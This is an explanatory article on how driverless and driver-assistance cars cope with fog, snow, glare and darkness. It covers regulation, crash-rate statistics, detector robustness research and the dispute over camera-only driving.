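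Waymo has since started driverless rides in Denver, its first commercial service in a city with substantial snow. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* puts the city's average snowfall at about 56 inches (142 cm) a year, compared with less than five inches in Nashville, previously the coldest city with the service. The 30-year average measured at the airport is 47 inches. Waymo did not announce whether its cars would operate during snowfall, so the opening is not evidence that they can.

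Waymo's cars are designed to come to a safe stop when conditions worsen, and the company compares this to a motorcyclist who shelters under an overpass. Stopping removes the danger of driving without being able to see the road, provided the car detects the problem early enough and finds a suitable place. However, a snow squall that stops one car is likely to stop every other car of the same design nearby, a problem that human drivers rarely cause. Any cars that stop in traffic lanes could block snowploughs or ambulances.

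### Weather limits as part of approval

NHTSA is investigating cars that are already on the road. In the European Union, an authority must approve an automated driving system before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the rules for this procedure, called type approval, and TNW explains how they address weather.

The regulation's definition of the operational design domain includes environmental restrictions, so weather limits need the authority's approval and the operator cannot set them alone. When the car reaches the boundary of its approved conditions, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

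Suppose a manufacturer's shuttle is approved to operate in fog only when visibility is at least 200 m. If visibility falls to 150 m during a trip, the shuttle must stop safely, even if the operator believes it could continue. After a crash in thicker fog, investigators could compare the conditions with the approved limit. In the US case, they have no such limit for FSD. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that drivers may not have known they were responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use the system.

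The shuttle can comply with this limit only if it can distinguish 200 m of visibility from 150 m, which is difficult in patchy fog. The regulation covers automated driving, not driver assistance, so it would not set weather limits for a system like FSD.

Waymo plans to start mapping Munich in the autumn and to launch a service there by late 2027. TNW notes that no approval yet covers driving in a Bavarian winter. Small-series approvals are also limited to 1,500 fully automated vehicles a year across the EU, according to Germany's approval authority. Europe may therefore be slow to gain experience with driverless cars in snow.

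### Crashes without distances

To find out how dangerous a driving system is in fog, researchers would need its crash rate there:

crash rate in fog = crashes in fog / distance driven in fog.

Public evidence gives an incomplete count of FSD crashes in poor visibility and does not show how far FSD has driven in those conditions. Suppose FSD had driven 2 billion miles during the period in which the nine crashes occurred. If 1 percent of that distance was in poor visibility, the rate would be one crash per 2.2 million miles, but if the share was 0.1 percent, it would be one per 220,000 miles. Even if the distance were known exactly, chance alone would make a rate based on only nine crashes uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction.

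The mileage data that NHTSA requested in July will not settle this, because the agency asked for monthly totals by driving mode and vehicle model, not by weather. It also asked for the time and exact location of each crash, which investigators can match with weather records, but they cannot do this for a monthly total of miles driven nationwide. Tesla might be able to calculate the distance driven in fog from its logs, if these record where and when FSD was in use.

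A crash rate would also need a fair comparison, such as people driving similar cars on the same roads in the same fog. Some drivers probably switch FSD off when fog thickens, so it would drive in easier conditions, while others may rely on it more because they can't see well themselves. The rate would also measure the driver and the software together, because a supervising driver prevents some crashes, so it could look acceptable even if drivers often had to intervene.

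The cause of a single crash is also hard to establish. Just before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, or that darkness or the flashing lights had impaired the cameras. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public can learn about such cases from redacted federal records. Without a record of the visibility and the car's own data, nobody can tell whether to count a crash as weather-related.

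Operators of driverless fleets could produce better crash figures, because they control every car and could compare its route with the weather along the way. But a fleet that pauses in heavy snow would have few crashes in those conditions because its cars were parked. To be useful, the figures would have to include the distance driven and the number of crashes for each range of visibility, along with how often the cars stopped and where.

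## What reduces the risk, and are cameras enough?

Engineers can reduce the risk by training the detector on harder images, controlling the exposure better, repairing damaged images, keeping the sensors clean, adding other kinds of sensor, or making the car slow down. Most published measurements concern the detector and its images. Far fewer concern slowing down, although it can prevent a collision even without a better detector.

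### Training on harder images

Detectors rely partly on texture, which snow, blur and noise destroy more easily than outlines. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary Cityscapes pictures together with repainted copies, which have different textures but the same outlines. The detector's average precision in the thickest synthetic fog rose from 18.7 to 26.2, and its score on clear pictures barely changed. In real rain, snow and darkness, the same method added no more than 1 point.

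On the everyday photographs of COCO, the method costs more. The score on corrupted pictures rose from 18.2 to 20.4, but the score on clean ones fell from 36.3 to 34.6. If a share p of all images is corrupted, average accuracy improves only when

2.2p > 1.7(1 − p),

or when p is above 44 percent. On Cityscapes, the break-even point is about 2 percent.

Developers can also add simulated weather to the training pictures. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study that added falling rain and drops on the windscreen to pictures from the KITTI dataset. This helped more on real rain than adding ordinary noise.

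Improving a detector's performance on one type of corruption may not improve it on another. Michaelis and colleagues cite an experiment in which training image classifiers on one type of corruption did not improve their accuracy on other types. This might happen with fog and noise because a detector in fog has to respond to much smaller differences in brightness than in clear air, which makes it more sensitive to noise. To resist noise, it would have to average neighbouring pixels, which blurs the thin legs of a distant pedestrian. A network can learn to do both, but training it only on foggy pictures won't prepare it for noise.

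Xu tested whether generated pictures can replace real ones in training, for darkness rather than weather. Xu used a CycleGAN to turn daytime pictures from BDD100K into night-time ones for training a small YOLOv5 detector. The original training sets each had 40,000 pictures, with different shares of real night pictures. The table gives the detector's mAP at night.

| Real night pictures in training | Without generated pictures | With generated pictures |
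|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| 5,000 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| 10,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
| 15,000 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| 20,000 | 45.5 | 45.7 |

When the detector had no real night pictures, adding generated ones raised its score by 6.1 points, while adding 5,000 real ones raised it by 10.1. With 20,000 real ones, the generated pictures made almost no difference. Training the generator also took 4,386 real night pictures, so the method mainly saves the work of labelling them. Some of the generated pictures had obvious flaws, such as green noise in the sky.

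### Adapting on the road

A detector can also adjust to the weather during use, without any labels. The method that Song, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *CD-Buffer*, propose stores the mean μ and spread σ of the detector's internal features on clear training pictures. On the road, the software compares new images with these values and updates part of the network to reduce

L = Σ ( |μ_road − μ_clear| + |σ_road − σ_clear| ),

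summed over the network's layers. It suppresses the features that differ most and corrects the others through small added layers. The table gives mAP at an intersection over union of 0.5. The detector in the simulated tests learned from KITTI, and the one in the real tests from Cityscapes.

| Condition | No adaptation | CD-Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated fog, visibility 50 m | 21.3 | 44.8 |
| Simulated fog, visibility 150 m | 50.5 | 68.4 |
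| Simulated rain, 200 mm/h | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Real fog (ACDC) | 16.5 | 24.5 |
| Real snow (ACDC) | 11.0 | 15.4 |
| Real rain (ACDC) | 7.8 | 13.7 |
| Real night (ACDC) | 4.8 | 8.9 |

The relative gains on real pictures are large, but the scores remain very low. The Faster R-CNN that Mahin and colleagues trained on clear BDD100K pictures scored about 60 on ACDC's fog pictures with no adaptation. The two tests may not cover the same classes, but the gap in scores is so wide that better training data probably matters much more than adaptation.

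Adaptation can also make a detector worse. Song and colleagues tested the methods over ten rounds of simulated fog, with visibility rising from 50 to 75 and then 150 m in each round. In the thinnest fog, the score of ActMAD, which they compared with CD-Buffer, fell from 64.7 in the first round to 46.7 in the tenth, below the unadapted detector's 50.5. CD-Buffer's score also fell, from 70.7 in the second round to 63.5 in the tenth.

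Without labels, the software cannot check whether an update helped. An empty country road also produces different features from a busy city street, and the software might "correct" that difference as if it were fog. A detector that keeps changing is no longer the one the developer tested, which weakens the safety case. Resetting it regularly to the tested version would limit the drift.

Liao and colleagues adapted their driving model with 32 samples before the test. The model plans one path from the cameras, one from the lidar and one from all sensors together, then learns from the plan it gave the highest probability. In simulated fog, this reduced the collision rate from 0.17 to 0.14 percent, a difference of about two collisions in 5,689 frames. The method depends on the model's confidence, which can be high even when the sensors recorded nothing useful.

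### Exposing the image for the detector

In 2021, Onzon and colleagues jointly trained a detector and a network that sets the camera's exposure, using detection errors to adjust both. They report a gain of more than 6 points of mAP over conventional automatic exposure in their paper, but more than 5 on their project page.

Onzon and colleagues proposed this as an alternative to high-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors, which they say produce severe artefacts in moving scenes, have lower resolution and are expensive. Their 2024 method still uses several exposures, but combines them inside the detector instead of merging them into one picture first. In their tests on difficult, high-contrast road scenes, it outperformed all the conventional merging and exposure methods they compared it with.

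In *JOCA*, Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025) used an algorithm to choose a camera's lens, sensor and mounting position in a driving simulator, while a network learned to set its exposure time and gain. With normal blur, the resulting camera scored 32.5 mAP, against 31.8 for the best conventional camera with learned exposure. With four times as much blur, it scored 30.3, against 27.1 for the conventional camera.

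For the blurrier scenes, the algorithm chose pixels 6.6 micrometres wide instead of 2.4. Larger pixels collect more light, so the exposure can be shorter, and a moving object's image crosses fewer of them. But the algorithm designed a separate camera for each level of blur and noise, while a real car has to use the same camera day and night. *JOCA* also ignores that a rolling shutter exposes different rows of a frame at different times.

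Exposure control can also balance blur against noise without a detector. *AdaptiveAE* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to do this for HDR photography, but it measures success by how good the pictures look, so its results provide little evidence about missed pedestrians.

Contreras and colleagues propose a modulo sensor, whose pixels restart from zero when they are full. If glare raises the brightness of a coat to 240 and of the asphalt beside it to 290, an ordinary 8-bit camera records 240 and 255. A modulo sensor records 240 and 34, and software uses the sudden jump to detect that the second pixel has wrapped around. A detector did about as well on the reconstructed pictures as on HDR pictures, and much better than on saturated ones. But noise or a sharp natural edge could cause errors in the reconstruction, because both can also produce sudden jumps.

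YOLO-EXB, a detector Wang and colleagues built for bad exposure and blur, seems to help less. It adds layers to YOLOv8n that relate distant parts of the image to each other. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, it scored 46.9 mAP, compared with 45.4 for YOLOv8n and 45.9 for YOLO11n.

Those scores are probably too high. Average precision cannot exceed a detector's highest recall, but under a looser overlap rule the same test gives YOLO-EXB an mAP of 68.8 and a recall of 45.2 percent. The evaluation software may have extended the precision-recall curve beyond the last box. With a threshold of 0.001, which keeps nearly all boxes, the scores are 38.7 for YOLO-EXB, 37.0 for YOLOv8n and 38.4 for YOLO11n.

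YOLO-EXB outscored YOLOv8n at the threshold of 0.5 because it did better on trucks, though it did slightly worse on cars. The small test set had no pedestrian labels, and Wang and colleagues did not study the detector's response time in detail.

### Repairing the image first

Software can remove fog from a picture by reversing the fog formula:

J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t.

Dividing by t makes the picture look clearer, but it magnifies the noise as much as the contrast, so a pedestrian is no easier to distinguish from the noise.

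Repairing images can still help a detector trained only on clear ones, because it makes foggy or rainy images more like those the detector learned from. Michaelis and colleagues cite studies in which removing rain improved recognition, but they note that image-repair methods usually handle only one type of distortion. In *RB-Dust*, removing dust with software improved the detection of people. When Sayed and Brostow removed motion blur before detection, accuracy improved on one set of images and collapsed on another.

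A repaired image can look better but contain less evidence of what was in the scene. A repair model typically learns to reduce the average error over all pixels. A pedestrian 60 m away might cover 340 of the 2.3 million pixels in a frame, so erasing the pedestrian barely raises that average. Smoothing away noise can therefore also remove the pedestrian's faint outline. Onzon and colleagues describe a similar problem in HDR cameras, where processing designed for human viewers favours smooth transitions over detail.

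A detector trained directly on damaged images can learn whatever amplification or smoothing helps it, so repairing the images first is worthwhile mainly when the developer cannot retrain the detector.

### Keeping the sensors clean

Wipers, washer jets, compressed air and heaters remove water, dirt and ice from a sensor's window. Smith and colleagues took measurements with drops on a camera's window, and their results suggest that cleaning could help a great deal, but they did not test a cleaning system. Waymo's description of its heated, self-cleaning sensors does not include figures for how much detection improves.

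Spray from a lorry on a wet road can cover a camera's window again moments after a wipe. The wiper also blocks the view. A car at 20 m/s travels 4 m during a 0.2-second blockage, which is acceptable if another camera covers the same area. Cleaning doesn't remove fog from the air or restore pixels that the sun has saturated.

### Combining different sensors

A car can merge data from its sensors early, inside one network, or late, by combining the object lists of separate detectors.

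Suppose that in fog the camera's detector misses 40 percent of pedestrians and the radar's misses 20 percent, independently of each other. With late fusion, a car that accepts any object either detector reports misses 8 percent, but it gets the false alarms of both. If it accepts only objects that both detectors report, it has far fewer false alarms but misses 52 percent.

Early fusion can use evidence that is too weak for either detector alone. Suppose the chance of a pedestrian ahead is 10 percent, and each sensor records a faint signal that is four times as likely when someone is there as when no one is. Either signal alone raises the probability to 31 percent. If the sensors' errors are independent, the two signals together raise it to 64 percent, above a 50 percent detection threshold.

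A network trained on good data from every sensor may keep relying on a sensor that has failed. Liao and colleagues darkened the camera images for their full model but left the lidar data unchanged, because lidar works in the dark. The collision rate still rose from 0.14 to 0.25 percent, and the path error from 0.39 to 0.57 m. Developers can prepare a network for such failures by blanking out one sensor at random during training.

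The extra sensors helped in simulated fog. In a replay of recorded drives, the full model had about 10 collisions, compared with about 16 for the camera-only version, although the test apparently did not degrade the radar data.

Extra sensors help less if the same weather affects all of them. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a detector that combined camera and lidar lost more than half its accuracy when simulated snow affected both. Fog and dust also impair both, so adding radar to a camera is more useful than adding lidar in those conditions. Lidar is more useful at night because it supplies its own light.

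The benefit of sensor fusion is harder to quantify from evidence gathered in real fog and snow. Linnhoff et al. and Smith et al. measured single sensors, not detectors that combine them. The Seeing Through Fog dataset contains recordings from several sensors in these conditions, so researchers can use it to compare detectors with and without a given sensor, but not to determine how a car would respond to what they detect.

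Thermal cameras record heat radiation from people and engines. They need no headlights, and low sun dazzles them less than it does ordinary cameras. Dense fog still scatters this radiation because the wavelength is similar to the size of the droplets. On a hot day, a pedestrian's clothes can be as warm as the road behind them, which makes the pedestrian hard to distinguish. A thermal camera is therefore likely to help most on cool, dark nights, when ordinary cameras need long exposures.

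### Driving slower, or not at all

Improving a detector adds less range as fog thickens. If a detector can find a pedestrian at half the contrast it needed before, its range grows by ln 2/β, where β is the fog's extinction coefficient. That gain is 23 m when visibility is 100 m, but only 12 m when visibility is 50 m.

The table compares a detector that needs 20 percent of a pedestrian's clear-air contrast with one that needs 10 percent. Each speed is the highest from which the car can stop within the detection distance on a wet road, assuming a 0.5-second delay and braking at 4 m/s². All figures are illustrative.

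| Visibility | Range, needs 20% | Safe speed | Range, needs 10% | Safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 54 m | 68 km/h | 77 m | 82 km/h |
| 50 m | 27 m | 46 km/h | 38 m | 56 km/h |

In the thicker fog, the weaker detector is safe at 46 km/h, while the better one is unsafe at 70 km/h. Slowing down therefore works with any detector, as long as the car can estimate its current detection range. A lower speed also makes an impact less severe if the estimate is wrong.

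However, a much slower car can be a hazard to the traffic behind it. A driverless fleet's operator can avoid this by parking its cars, as Waymo said it would in snow beyond its system's ability. This removes the risk from those cars, but some of their passengers will drive themselves instead. The overall effect on road safety depends on how well those people drive in the same weather.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

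Supporters of the camera-only approach, which Tesla adopted when it removed radar, argue that people drive by sight, so cameras should be enough. They also say that extra sensors can contradict the cameras, add parts that can fail and raise the price, and that a large fleet can supply the data to make cameras good enough. Critics reply that a single cause can blind every camera on a car at once, and that radar still measures distance in fog.

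People drive by sight, which shows that light carries enough information for driving in ordinary conditions. It doesn't show the same for thick fog, which reduces contrast as much for the eye as for a camera. People who drive safely through fog do so largely by slowing down. Concluding from human driving that cameras are enough also assumes that a camera and its software match the eye and brain. Kotseruba and Tsotsos's results on overexposed photographs give some reason to doubt that assumption.

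Sensors do disagree, and badly combined data can be worse than no extra data. When Dong and colleagues introduced errors into the correction of lidar points for the car's own motion, BEVFusion scored well below BEVFormer's result on clean images. BEVFormer uses only cameras, so it doesn't need this correction. But disagreement between sensors is also a warning, and a car that relies only on cameras may never get that warning when fog affects all of them.

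**Adding sensors adds parts that can fail.** If two sensors break independently, each on one trip in 1,000, at least one will break on about one trip in 500, nearly twice as often as a single sensor would, but both will break on only one trip in a million. The second sensor improves safety if the car can slow down and stop with only one working, but it mainly adds breakdowns if the software needs both at all times.

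A cheaper system can prevent more crashes than a more effective one if it reaches more cars. For example, a system that prevents 40 percent of certain crashes in 3 million cars prevents more than one that prevents 50 percent in 2 million similar cars. This could justify leaving a sensor out of a driver-assistance system, but it doesn't show that cameras detect enough. The benefit could also shrink if drivers trust the cheaper system more than its performance in fog justifies.

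**A large fleet supplies more training data**, which helps with conditions that the detector has rarely encountered. In Xu's experiment, the first 5,000 real night pictures added 10.1 points and the next 15,000 added only 3.6. The detector was small and its training run was short, so a larger one might keep improving for longer. But more data can't help a detector find a pedestrian who leaves no trace in the image.

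**One cause can blind every camera.** This is the strongest argument against using cameras alone, and it applies most to fog and dust. Glare mainly affects the cameras that face the sun, but when a car drives towards a low sun, those cameras cover the road ahead. Another camera beside them would help if a lens broke, but it would be exposed to the same glare. Critics recommend lidar as the backup, but fog and dust can blind it too.

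The physics and the outdoor measurements both support the claim that radar measures distance in fog. That does not mean radar can identify a pedestrian or reliably pick out a stopped car. It is best at tracking a moving vehicle ahead in the same lane. NHTSA's published summaries do not show whether radar would have prevented any of the Tesla crashes.

On this evidence, a camera with radar is safer than a camera alone for a car that keeps driving in fog or dust, provided the software combines the two well. A camera-only car could still be safe if it slowed down early enough, but it would have to detect its loss of range without a second kind of sensor to check against.

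Comparing the crash rates of Tesla and Waymo cannot settle whether cameras are enough, because their cars also differ in software, maps, routes and human supervision. A fair test would need two versions of the same car, one with radar and one without, each with software trained for its own sensors. Both would drive the same roads in real fog, rain, dust and low sun, with instruments recording the visibility. Researchers would measure how far away each version reliably detects a pedestrian and a stopped car, how often it brakes when nothing is in the way, and whether it slows down in time.

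Suppose the camera-only version detected the stopped car at 60 m and the version with radar detected it at 110 m. On the wet road in the table above, the camera-only car could safely drive at 72 km/h and the car with radar at 100 km/h. The test would then show how much slower a camera-only car has to drive in fog, and whether it actually slows down that much.
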